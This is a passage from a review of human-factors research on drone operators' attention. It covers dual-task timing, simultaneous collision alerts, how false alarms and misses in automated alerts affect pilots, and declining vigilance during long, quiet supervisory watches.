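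The strict single-channel theory makes a clearer prediction about time: doing two tasks together should take as long as doing one after the other. In the 2003 experiment, reporting on a bunker took about 19 seconds, as did noticing and correcting a gauge failure. The strict theory therefore predicts about 38 seconds for both, while perfect sharing would take about 19.

In the basic version, pairs of tasks on the two monitors generally took even longer than the sum, presumably because pilots lost time switching between them. With the alarm, pilots completed an inspection on one monitor and a gauge task on the other in less than the sum, as multiple-resource theory predicts, but there were too few such pairs for a statistical test. In 2002, with both tasks on the same aircraft and no prizes, pairs in the sound version took five or six seconds longer than the sum, although this excess was only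 marginally reliable.

In a strict queue, the later task should also wait longer the sooner it arrives after the earlier one. The 2003 data showed no such pattern (a correlation of 0.13). Instead, the pilots seemed to finish the earlier task faster when another soon followed, with a correlation of 0.68 between the gap and the time taken on the earlier task. Wickens and colleagues thought the pilots had made an extra effort. But the analysis included only overlapping tasks, so a long gap could occur only when the earlier task took a long time. This alone could produce much of the correlation.

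To test the single-resource theory, the researchers rated the difficulty of each task and added up the ratings. In ordinary flight, for example, steering scored 1.0, searching 0.7 and watching the gauges 0.3, for a total of 2.0. Inspecting a bunker while reporting a gauge failure came to 3.3. Across the six combinations of version and number of aircraft, the totals correlated strongly with the share of bunkers found (0.93) and the number of repeated instructions (0.96). They predicted the share of gauge failures noticed less well (0.49) and the time to notice them hardly at all (0.18), because the totals largely left out the difference between seeing and hearing. Even the high correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only six averages.

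The sound alert results support multiple-resource theory, which holds that seeing and hearing draw on separate supplies of attention, but total difficulty better explains the visual search results. IMPRINT, the Army's workload-modelling software, used the theory to predict correctly that the alarm would help pilots with the gauges, but it also wrongly predicted that they would find more bunkers. The theory can estimate how much attention an alert frees, but not which task the operator will then attend to.

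### Two alerts at once

The Illinois experiments mostly presented one gauge failure at a time. NASA later examined simultaneous alerts in a study of collision warnings. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues) reports data from fifteen active-duty drone pilots, who supervised one, three or five simulated Reapers for forty minutes at a time. The averages leave out the pilot who had the most trouble, whose data the team removed because of extremely slow responses and frequent failures to keep a safe distance (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018, slides for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project*).

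A caution sounded about 55 seconds before another aircraft would come too close, and a more urgent warning sounded at about 25 seconds. The pilot's display showed traffic around only the selected Reaper. A conflict was "focused" if it involved that Reaper and "unfocused" if it involved another of the pilot's Reapers. In an unfocused conflict, the pilot still heard the alert and saw a banner, but had to select the threatened Reaper before steering it. The slides apply these terms to the intruding aircraft, but the terms describe what the pilot's display showed, not what the pilot was concentrating on.

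The times below run from the alert to the pilot's first avoiding command.

| Conflict | One Reaper | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, selected Reaper | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Single, another Reaper | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two at once, selected Reaper | 14.2 s | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Two at once, another Reaper | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |

Pilots took 11 to 13 seconds longer to steer the unselected Reaper when two conflicts began together. Changing the selection added only two or three seconds when there was a single conflict, so it explains little of this delay. The pilots usually dealt with the selected Reaper before the other one. Supervising five Reapers instead of three made no consistent difference, so the delay came more from overlapping alerts than from the number of aircraft.

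The rise from about 12 seconds for a single conflict to 17 for the selected Reaper in a pair is harder to interpret, because every pair began with cautions, while the single conflicts included urgent warnings, to which pilots responded much faster. This problem does not affect the gap between 17 and 30 seconds, since both conflicts in a pair began with the same kind of alert.

A pilot who takes 30 seconds to respond to a caution has about 25 seconds left, which is when the urgent warning would sound. Monk and colleagues report that some pilots noticed the other conflict only then, and pilots later asked for more distinct sounds when several conflicts overlapped. The repeated alert seems to have been an effective safeguard, because only 3 of 265 conflicts ended with aircraft too close together, and one of those was due to a slow response.

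The 14.2-second figure for one Reaper appears only in the slides. It describes a different situation, in which two intruders threatened the same aircraft and a single turn might avoid both. That situation is the closest match to an operator with one combat aircraft, but only when the alerts call for the same response. A missile warning and an engine fault need separate responses, so one might wait as the unselected Reaper did.

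Performance dropped more on tasks that had no alert. Pilots were supposed to keep each Reaper circling over a target for four or five minutes and then move it on. They overran by an average of 16 seconds with one Reaper, 76 with three and 214 with five. After avoiding a collision, they took 46 seconds to put a Reaper back on course with one Reaper and 70 with five. A sound marked the start of a conflict but not its end, so pilots had to remember the aircraft or notice that its banner had disappeared.

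## Unreliable alerts: what false alarms and misses do to attention

The alarm in the earlier Illinois simulations never missed a gauge failure and never sounded without one. Alerts on a real aircraft will miss some failures and raise some false alarms, because the readings behind them are often ambiguous. Warnings about future events are especially prone to error. A collision warning, for example, can turn out wrong because either aircraft may change course or meet a shift in the wind (Colcombe, 2006, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*). A later warning would be more accurate but would leave the pilot less time to act.

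### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory applies to automatic detectors as well as to human observers. When there is a fault, the detector either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When there is none, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). Once the detector's sensitivity, d′, is fixed, the designer can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. Lowering the threshold, the strength of evidence needed to trigger an alert, catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

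Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β, meaning how many times likelier a reading is with a fault than without one. The best value is

β* = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

where p is the probability of a fault and each cost is the loss compared with the correct response. If faults are rare, the best threshold is higher, because most suspicious readings come from a healthy system. If misses are expensive, it is lower.

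All the figures in this example, including those in the table, are invented. Suppose one fault occurs in a 240-minute watch and a detector checks for a fault once a minute. It catches 95 per cent of faults and gives a false alert in 5 per cent of the 239 fault-free minutes. The operator then gets about 12 false alerts per watch and an average of 0.95 true ones, so only about 7 per cent of alerts are true. The table compares this setting with a higher threshold on the same detector, assuming that its readings follow normal distributions of equal spread.

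| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 95% | 76% |
| Fault-free minutes with a false alert | 5% | 0.5% |
| False alerts per watch | 12 | 1.2 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 7% | 39% |
| Setting is best if a miss costs | 239 times a false alarm | 11 times a false alarm |

The last row comes from the formula, where (1 − p)/p is 239 for one fault in 240 minutes. The low threshold corresponds to a β of 1, so it is best when a miss is 239 times as bad as a false alarm. The higher threshold corresponds to a β of about 21.

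An undetected engine failure could easily do 239 times as much harm as a needless look at a gauge. Designers therefore usually set thresholds low, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the "fail-safe approach". Most alerts may then be false even if the detector is good, because the events are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes this argument about rear-end collisions. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false.

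The formula treats each false alarm as a separate loss, but a false alarm may also make the operator slower to respond to the next alert, even if that alert is true.

### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance, the readiness to act on an alert, and reliance, the readiness to trust that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) presented them as two possible dimensions of trust. His later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, treated them as two forms of response to a warning system. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

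Researchers still disagree about whether the terms refer to states of mind or to behaviour. Colcombe treats them as cognitive states, whereas *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines them by observable behaviour. Behaviour is easier to measure, and what people say about their trust in an alert does not always match how they use it.

In the example of the 240-minute watch, the odds of a fault in any given minute are 1 to 239 before taking the detector into account. An alert raises them to about 1 to 13, and silence lowers them to about 1 to 4,500. The operator can therefore safely ignore the gauges for most of the watch. If a miss is 239 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should also respond to every alert, which few people would find easy to keep up for four hours when about thirteen in fourteen alerts are false.

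An operator who can also check the raw readings should require less evidence of a fault after an alert and more after silence. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Even perfect adjustment often helps little. If the person and the alert each have a d′ of 1, their best combined d′ is about 1.3. If the alert's d′ is 0.5, the combined value is about 1.08, and a person who trusts the alert too much can do worse than with no alert. If the alert's d′ is 2, the combined value is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

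These calculations assume that the operator sees the raw readings equally well whether or not an alert has sounded. But an operator searching the ground for targets may not be looking at the gauges. Predicting the effect of an unreliable alert therefore requires knowing where the operator looks.

### Where the pilots looked

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in the Illinois simulator. Each pilot flew one aircraft and again had to inspect assigned buildings, search for camouflaged targets and watch the gauges. The gauges failed ten times in all. If the pilot had not noticed a failure within thirty seconds, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded.

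The pilots flew in four groups. The first had no alert, and the second had a perfect one. The third had an alert that produced three false alarms and one miss, and the fourth had one that produced three misses and one false alarm. The researchers rated both imperfect alerts as 60 per cent reliable. They told the pilots which kind of error to expect more often, but not how many errors there would be.

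| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary flight** | | | | |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Time to respond to a target | 6.1 s | 6.5 s | 7.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Gauge failures noticed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to respond to a gauge failure | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Gaze on the camera picture | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
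| Gaze on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| **During a target inspection** | | | | |
| Gauge failures noticed | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a gauge failure | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The published gaze shares add up to more than 100 per cent in every group when the two other displays are included, so the differences between groups are more informative than the exact values. The 19-second figure is also odd, because the pilots without an alert took only 11.5 seconds on average to respond. The two averages presumably cover different failures.

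Misses drew the pilots' eyes from the camera picture to the gauges. Pilots with the miss-prone alert could not assume that silence meant a healthy aircraft, so they spent more than three times as much of their time on the gauges as pilots with the perfect alert. They looked at the camera picture less than any other group and found the fewest camouflaged targets. The evidence for this explanation weakens at each step. The difference in gauge-watching between the two imperfect alerts was statistically reliable (p = 0.03), the difference in time on the camera picture fell just short of statistical reliability (p = 0.06), and the evidence that the groups differed in targets found was weaker still (p = 0.10). More time on the camera picture also did not always lead to more targets found, since pilots with the perfect alert looked at it more than those with no alert but found slightly fewer targets.

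Despite the extra checking, pilots with the miss-prone alert noticed 58 per cent of gauge failures during inspections, against 92 per cent for those with no alert. When their alert sounded, they looked at the gauges within four seconds, as quickly as pilots with the perfect alert, so most of the failures they overlooked were probably ones the alert had missed.

False alarms delayed the response instead. During an inspection, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, 11.5 seconds longer than those with the perfect alert. They then seem to have spent about seven more seconds checking that the failure was real. They noticed fewer than half of the failures in time. A goal on the US Navy's 2001 list was to deliver alerts up to four seconds sooner, so a few false alarms could add far more delay than faster equipment would remove.

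Three false alarms were enough to produce this delay. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of that group's alerts were still true, depending on whether the ten failures include the false alarms, compared with only 7 per cent in the worked example. However, the researchers had warned the pilots to expect false alarms, which may account for some of the delay.

Neither false alarms nor misses measurably affected flying or the reports on assigned buildings. The pilots again put these two tasks first, and their search and gauge monitoring suffered.

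### A gunner who also runs a robot

The US Army considered having tank gunners also operate an unmanned ground vehicle. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested this with 24 students in a simulated tank. On each fifteen-minute drive, the gunner looked for ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians around the tank while answering a spoken question every 33 seconds. The gunner also used the unmanned vehicle to look for targets elsewhere, either watching its video, examining pictures it took while driving itself, or steering it.

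An icon on the screen and a belt with eight vibrating pads indicated the direction of hostile soldiers, but not of civilians. Half the students had cues prone to false alarms, which pointed to all ten hostile soldiers and gave eight false alarms. The other half had cues prone to misses, which pointed to only two soldiers and gave no false alarms. The researchers also counted ten occasions without a target, so both systems were right 12 times out of 20, or 60 per cent.

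Averaged over all the students, the type of error made no reliable difference to the number of hostile soldiers or civilians found. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a later account of the same experiment, also compares it with an earlier one in which other students had perfect cues. In that comparison, students found reliably more hostile soldiers with perfect or false-alarm-prone cues than with miss-prone ones. This contrasts with the gauge task in Illinois, where false alarms did more harm. In the tank, the false-alarm-prone cues covered every soldier, while the miss-prone cues left out most of them.

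The error type did matter when the students steered the robot. They found 77 per cent of the robot's targets with false-alarm-prone cues and 64 per cent with miss-prone ones. With the miss-prone cues, they may have had to keep searching around the tank for soldiers the cues had missed. They also found more of the civilians around the tank with those cues, 49 per cent against 36 per cent across the three robot tasks. That difference was not statistically reliable, but it is consistent with the extra gauge-watching in the Illinois experiment.

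Students differed widely in how they coped. Chen and Terrence asked them how well they could focus and shift their attention, then divided them at the median score. The table gives the share of hostile soldiers found, using averages from the 2008 report.

| Self-rated control of attention | Robot task | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Watching video | 82% | 60% |
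| Low | Examining pictures | 66% | 49% |
| Low | Steering | 72% | 40% |
| High | Watching video | 74% | 62% |
| High | Examining pictures | 47% | 60% |
| High | Steering | 59% | 64% |

Students with low scores did much better with false-alarm-prone cues, finding an average of 73 per cent of the soldiers, compared with 50 per cent with miss-prone cues. The researchers inferred that these students had trouble doing the tasks together and followed the cues, which worked only if the cues pointed to every soldier. When the students had to steer the robot, the share they found with miss-prone cues fell to 40 per cent. That was still twice the share that the cues indicated, so they did not depend on the cues entirely.

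Chen and Terrence concluded that students with high scores did better with miss-prone cues. These students did do better with them at finding civilians and the robot's targets, but the averages in the table do not support the conclusion for hostile soldiers. They found 60 per cent of the soldiers with false-alarm-prone cues and 62 per cent with miss-prone ones. The later account describes their performance as similar with both.

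These comparisons involve only five to seven students per group, and when the researchers also divided them by spatial ability, two groups had one member each. The experiment suggests that the better threshold may depend on the operator, but it is too small to base crew selection on. Asking operators how much they trust the alert may not help either, because students with high and low scores reported similar trust in the cues but used them differently.

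### Which error does more harm

In 2006, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, with little overlap. But a year later, with McCarley, they found that false alarms reduced both. False alarms harmed the task the alert supported more than misses did, and harmed the other task at least as much. They attributed this to a general loss of trust in the system.

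There were already signs of such a spillover in the eye-tracking experiment. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert looked at the gauges about as often as pilots with no alert, even though nearly every failure triggered a warning. If false alarms affected only compliance, these pilots should have looked at the gauges about as rarely as pilots with the perfect alert.

Wickens and Colcombe found nearly the opposite effect on the other task. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while an alert warned them of conflicts on a traffic display. Eighty aircraft appeared in each fourteen-minute run. In the first experiment, a simple on-off alert made ten false alarms and ten misses per run. In the second, it had a lower threshold and made sixteen false alarms and four misses. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alert but controlled the cursor better.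 However, in the abstract of a dissertation covering four experiments with similar tasks, Colcombe reports that more false alarms led to worse cursor control and poorer memory. The article and the dissertation probably share some data, so the contradiction is hard to explain.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, so the operator can safely pay less attention to the raw readings while the alert is silent and more to the other task. But it also produces more alerts, and each one can interrupt that task. Whether the other task benefits overall depends partly on how often the alerts sound. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, the on-off alert sounded about once every 14 seconds. In the worked example it would sound about once every 19 minutes, so interruptions would take up little of the watch. The greater danger is that the operator would stop taking the alerts seriously, since about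 93 per cent would be false, compared with 28 per cent in the experiment.

Nobody in these studies faced such a low proportion of true alerts, and the effect of false alarms may not grow steadily with their number. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable cues. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

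A single reliability figure is a poor guide to how false alarms and misses will affect an operator's attention. Chen and Terrence report that a 2005 review by Wickens and Dixon found that an alert less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. The detector in the worked example is right in 95 per cent of minutes, yet only 7 per cent of its alerts are true. If it never sounded, it would be right in 239 minutes out of 240 but would catch no faults. A designer needs to know what share of faults the alert catches, what share of its alerts are true, and how often it will sound.

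The experiments do not establish that one type of error is always worse. For an operator with one combat aircraft, which is worse depends largely on how quickly the event develops. If a missile is approaching, an operator who hesitates for 12 seconds because of earlier false alarms may be no better off than if the alert had never sounded. With a slow fuel leak, the same hesitation matters little, but a missed alert could lead to the loss of the aircraft unless the operator happens to check the gauge. A low threshold therefore suits the fuel alert better than the missile alert, provided that its false alarms do not also make the operator doubt the missile warning.

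## Two-hour and four-hour watches with little to do

The customs pilots at Nogales sat at the controls for two hours at a time. Missions in the Illinois simulator lasted 50 to 80 minutes, with a new target to inspect every few minutes. Longer watches with less to do are harder to study because they produce few events to score, but researchers have run several simulations of two or four hours. Most participants did worse or looked away more as time passed, which is consistent with the boredom that serving crews report. A few did very well despite long distractions, and one of them gave a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the idea of using a chime to counter inattention.

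### A late decline on the harder task

In a two-hour simulation, 131 psychology students each supervised four unmanned aircraft that flew their own routes. About two small tasks a minute needed a response, and the two most important kinds involved checking images. In one, the student counted green diamonds among other symbols. In the other, the student checked whether software had marked the right tanks for attack. Enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones in size and gun-barrel length. For both tasks, the software recommended an answer and waited for the student to confirm or change it, as in management by consent. Its recommendations were right 87 per cent of the time for about half the students and 60 per cent for the rest.

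The table shows how far accuracy had moved from its level in the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, a change of 0.8 is large.

| Minutes into the watch | Diamonds, 87% software | Diamonds, 60% software | Tanks, 87% software | Tanks, 60% software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | +0.37 | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81 | −1.05 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
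| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.28 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks did not drop for the first 45 minutes, but it was low for the next hour before recovering completely. The researchers suggested that the students made a final effort because the map showed the aircraft nearing the end of their routes. Accuracy on the diamonds was worst in the first hour and mostly recovered in the second.

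Some of these swings probably occurred because some pictures were harder than others. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, and both groups did badly on the diamonds in the same two periods. A few hard pictures could have caused that if everyone saw them in the same order. The decline on the tanks is more convincing because it lasted an hour, but it began later than is usual in laboratory watches, where most of the decline occurs in the first 20 to 30 minutes.

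The researchers had expected tired students to accept more of the software's recommendations to save effort. For the tanks, the students accepted fewer recommendations as time passed, especially from the less reliable software. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. One proposed explanation is that weighing the software's advice had become an extra task that tired students dropped. They may also have learned from its mistakes, but that would not explain why they ended up agreeing too rarely. After the first 45 minutes, they also left more pictures unopened.

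Under management by consent, a tired operator may therefore reject the automation's good proposals, or let them expire without looking, rather than approve everything. These students had no weapons training and nothing at stake, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

### Soldiers on a quiet map

The US Army wanted to know how soon performance falls on a quiet mission and what might prevent it. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested 22 soldiers, who were not specifically drone operators, in a simulator built for training drone crews. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. The mission lasted four hours, with a 15-minute break in the middle. One half had four events a minute and the other had 19, and the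 order of the halves varied between soldiers.

In the quiet half, the soldiers got about 92 per cent right in the first 15 minutes, 88 per cent in the next 15 and roughly 80 per cent after that. Response times, averaged over both halves, rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.21 in the second and 1.28 in the third, then levelled off. The soldiers' performance had therefore stopped declining by 45 minutes, when the students' accuracy on the tanks was only beginning to fall.

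There is only weak evidence that the lack of events caused the decline in accuracy in the quiet half. Accuracy in the busy half averaged 91 per cent with no reliable decline, but an analysis of both halves together found no reliable effect on accuracy, and the decline in the quiet half was only just significant by itself (p = 0.05). When the soldiers came back for a second session, their accuracy fell in the busy half too. The published response times are also inconsistent. The text describes the soldiers as slower in the quiet half, but the averages given are 1.05 seconds for the quiet half and 1.45 for the busy one.

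The second session tested two remedies. One group also had to keep the aircraft's camera on a target by hand. Another wore a visor with a bright blue-green light for five minutes before the mission and five more during the break. A third group had neither. Accuracy in the quiet half changed over time in different ways across the groups (p = 0.025), but no single comparison remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Two of the groups had five soldiers each and the other had ten, and Kelley and colleagues called the results inconclusive. The light group's accuracy fell in the first hour and rose in the second, a pattern that may be worth testing on more people. All the soldiers had to go without caffeine, the most familiar remedy for a dull watch, for 16 hours before each session.

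The experiment also came close to testing alerts, though the researchers did not intend it to. Every two minutes, a sound prompted the soldiers to rate their workload from one to five. About 60 of these prompts in two hours did not keep the soldiers' accuracy from falling. It might have fallen further without them, but every soldier heard the prompts, so there was no comparison group. Most soldiers gave the same rating throughout, so they may have been answering without much thought.

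### Four targets in four hours

Four events a minute is 480 in two hours, which is a lot for a quiet patrol. In an MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) gave participants four targets in four hours. Each participant supervised three aircraft, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat. Hart tested 39 people and obtained complete data from 30, of whom 43 per cent had military experience.

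The vehicles searched for and tracked targets by themselves, and moved so slowly that one needed almost an hour to cross the map. One target became detectable at the start of each hour. The participant had to classify it as hostile, unknown or friendly, approve any weapon launch, answer occasional chat messages and review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Three participants at a time sat in one room, each with a separate mission. They had snacks, phones, books and a second screen with internet access.

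Utilization is the share of available time an operator spends handling tasks, excluding time spent only watching. The required utilization was 1.87 per cent, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants raised their total utilization to 11.4 per cent, or 27 minutes, by ordering searches and revising plans without being asked. They reached about the same level whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30.

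Participants with higher utilization found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles spent less time tracking the targets they had found, apparently because the participants' changes disrupted the automation's plan. These participants also answered chat questions less accurately. These are correlations, so they do not prove that giving operators more to do would change their results.

Hart used video to judge participants' attention. They counted as attentive when they only watched or operated the display, divided when they did something else while looking at it, such as eating, and distracted when they were not looking at it. On average, they were attentive 34 per cent of the time, divided 22 per cent and distracted 44 per cent. Attentive time fell until the third hour and then levelled off. The video could not reveal daydreaming, so the 34 per cent may be too high.

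More than a third of the participants destroyed every hostile target, but five destroyed none in four hours. In an earlier ten-minute version of the mission, everyone destroyed at least one, though that version gave them more chances because it had five hostile targets instead of two.

The table lists the eight best participants. The score combines how many targets they found and destroyed with how quickly they did so, on a scale from 0 (best) to 8.

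| Rank | Score | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 36% |

The winner hardly spoke and kept her eyes on the display. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, but turned back to his mission about 42 times an hour on average. The woman he argued with rarely looked at her own mission and did not make the top eight. Hart concluded that distraction need not harm performance if people switch back often enough, and might even help by keeping them alert.

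The runner-up is weaker evidence for this than he first appears, since he was more attentive and less distracted than the average participant. The people in sixth and seventh place, who were distracted for about 70 per cent of the time, are better examples. However, Hart singled them all out after seeing the scores, and across the whole group more attentive participants tended to do better (a correlation of 0.37, p = 0.056).

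Participants in this mission could also look away without missing much. A window opened by itself when a vehicle found a target, and each chat message came with a tone and a box that blinked until the participant clicked on it. A participant who glanced at the screen at even intervals of 86 seconds would see anything that stayed there for several minutes, but would catch only about one in three events that lasted 30 seconds, the time that Illinois pilots had to deal with a failing gauge.

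### Chimes to bring attention back

The same laboratory then tried to get other operators to switch their attention back to the display as the runner-up had. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues reasoned that a sound could prompt operators to do this at intervals. They describe the runner-up as distracted about 45 per cent of the time and attentive for 37 per cent. Hart's text and table both have him attentive for the larger share and distracted for the smaller, so the later paper probably swapped the figures. The swap made him look like a typical participant who had succeeded through switching, when he had paid more attention than most.

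Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour sessions on different days, one with chimes and one without, in varying order. Each again supervised four vehicles, this time with six targets to find, three of them hostile. The students could read, use laptops, eat and talk, but had to wear wireless headphones. The chime, four notes resembling a doorbell, sounded more often at some times than at others. It followed a cycle the researchers had fixed in advance, so its timing did not depend on the mission or on where the student was looking.

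An alert normally points to an event, but these chimes only reminded students to look at the display. Students who were already looking had no use for them, and some told the researchers they did not understand why the system was prompting them. The chimes resembled an alert that is always false, except that students did not have the extra work of checking a gauge.

The required utilization was 2.1 per cent, about five minutes per session. The students' actual utilization averaged 14.6 per cent, or 35 minutes. The chimes did not change this, or how the students divided their time between attention and distraction. Scores were slightly worse with the chimes, but not reliably so. A paired comparison of nine people has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

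There was also little inattention to correct. These students were attentive for 64 per cent of the time and distracted for 12 per cent, compared with 34 and 44 per cent in Hart's experiment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues pointed to the students' low scores on a questionnaire about how easily they became bored. Money may also have contributed, since the students earned $400 for two sessions, whereas Hart's participants earned $125 for one. Both experiments offered a $250 gift card for the best score, but nine people competed for it here, compared with 39 in Hart's. Even in this group, familiarity reduced attention, to an average of 58 per cent of the time in the second session.

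### One correlation out of nine

The researchers then checked whether each student's attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. It did so reliably for one student. He was the least attentive of the nine in the session with chimes, attentive for 40 per cent of the time and distracted for 31 per cent. The researchers concluded that chimes might help people who are easily distracted.

Nine tests give chance nine opportunities. At the usual 5 per cent level, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the nine tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself nine times, or 0.63. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

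1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. If the tests were two-sided, about half of the false positives would go in the wrong direction, with attention falling as chimes became more frequent. The chance of at least one in the expected direction would then be about 20 per cent.

The true risk may be higher than either figure. Attention drifts slowly, so a student's behavior in one period resembles their behavior in the one before. The chimes also rose and fell slowly. Two series that change slowly are more likely to correlate by chance than two series whose values are independent from one period to the next, and a standard correlation test does not allow for this.

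In the researchers' favour, the match appeared in the student with the most room for improvement. If they had named the least attentive student in advance and tested only him, the risk of a false positive would have been the usual 5 per cent. But they designed the chimes to help everyone and examined this student's results separately after the group results showed no benefit.

His scores don't establish whether the chimes helped him. He did better than the group average with chimes and worse than the average without them, which the researchers took as a sign that the chimes had helped. But he did worse with chimes than he did without them. The session with chimes was his first, so inexperience could explain the difference, though the effects of practice and chimes can't be separated in one person who did each session once.

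### When an interruption helps

In experiments by Speier and colleagues, interruptions helped people on simple tasks by drawing their spare attention back to the work, which gives some reason to expect a benefit here. Interruptions hurt performance on complex tasks, and McFarlane and Latorella add that more frequent interruptions hurt it more.

The MIT result fits this explanation if most of the students had little idle time to begin with. They had very little required work, but they filled the time with searches and plans of their own and mostly kept watching, so there was little lost attention for an interruption to restore. Hart's participants would have been a better group to test, since they were distracted for almost half the time.

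Speier's participants, however, were making decisions rather than waiting for rare events. An interruption may improve someone's thinking about a problem already on the screen without helping them notice something new. The soldiers' results also suggest this, since a prompt every two minutes did not maintain their accuracy.

### Delivery pilots who stayed engaged

A recent study of working drone pilots seems to contradict the evidence of decline. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots employed by Wing, a drone-delivery company, on a simulated version of their own job. The drones assigned and flew deliveries by themselves. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could respond mainly by pausing deliveries. Each pilot completed two one-hour trials, supervising about 30 drones in the first and an average of 76 in the second.

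The pilots spent almost 80 per cent of their recorded viewing time on the four displays. They rated their workload as low, even with the larger fleet, and answered 92 to 96 per cent of questions about the situation correctly. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk" the idea that more drones harm performance. However, six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, so practice could have offset the added difficulty.

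The high scores on the questions are also somewhat less impressive than they look. In each ten-minute block, the pilots had to name the aircraft flying most erratically and say twice whether they expected deliveries to stop or restart soon. When no aircraft posed a threat, any aircraft on the display counted as correct. The correct answer to the other two questions was "no" in every block, although in the weather block it counted only if the pilot had already paused deliveries. A pilot who named an aircraft at random and otherwise always answered "no" would have scored at least 14 out of 18, or 78 per cent.

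In the weather block, the text of the weather report changed after about two minutes to conditions that required a pause, with no sound or flashing to announce it. In their first session, four of the six pilots still had not paused deliveries more than two minutes after the change, and three of those four apparently had not done so after more than five minutes. The pilots did better in the second session, when they knew what might happen. Adams and colleagues noted that differences in the briefings had affected the results, because the first two pilots did not know when to expect an update.

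These pilots watched mostly the traffic display and gave the weather report only about 3 per cent of their glances. Staying engaged with one display did not keep them from missing a change on another. An alert with a clear meaning, such as a tone when the weather crosses a limit, would probably have helped them more than a chime used to remind them to pay attention.

The trials also gave the pilots little chance to become bored. Each one-hour trial included three encounters with crewed aircraft and the change in the weather. The researchers also asked five questions in every ten-minute block, three about the situation and two about workload. The pilots were doing their professional work and knew that the researchers were tracking their eyes.

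### What would reconcile the results

All these watches count as quiet, but they differed enormously in how often something needed a response.

| Watch | Length | What needed a response |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students with four aircraft | 2 h | 2 jobs a minute |
| Kelley and colleagues, quiet half | 2 h | 4 events a minute and a rating every 2 minutes |
| Hart | 4 h | 4 targets, a plan every 10 to 30 minutes and some chat |
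| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | 4 h | 6 targets and other brief tasks, 5 minutes of work in all |
| Adams and colleagues | 1 h | 4 unexpected events and 30 questions |

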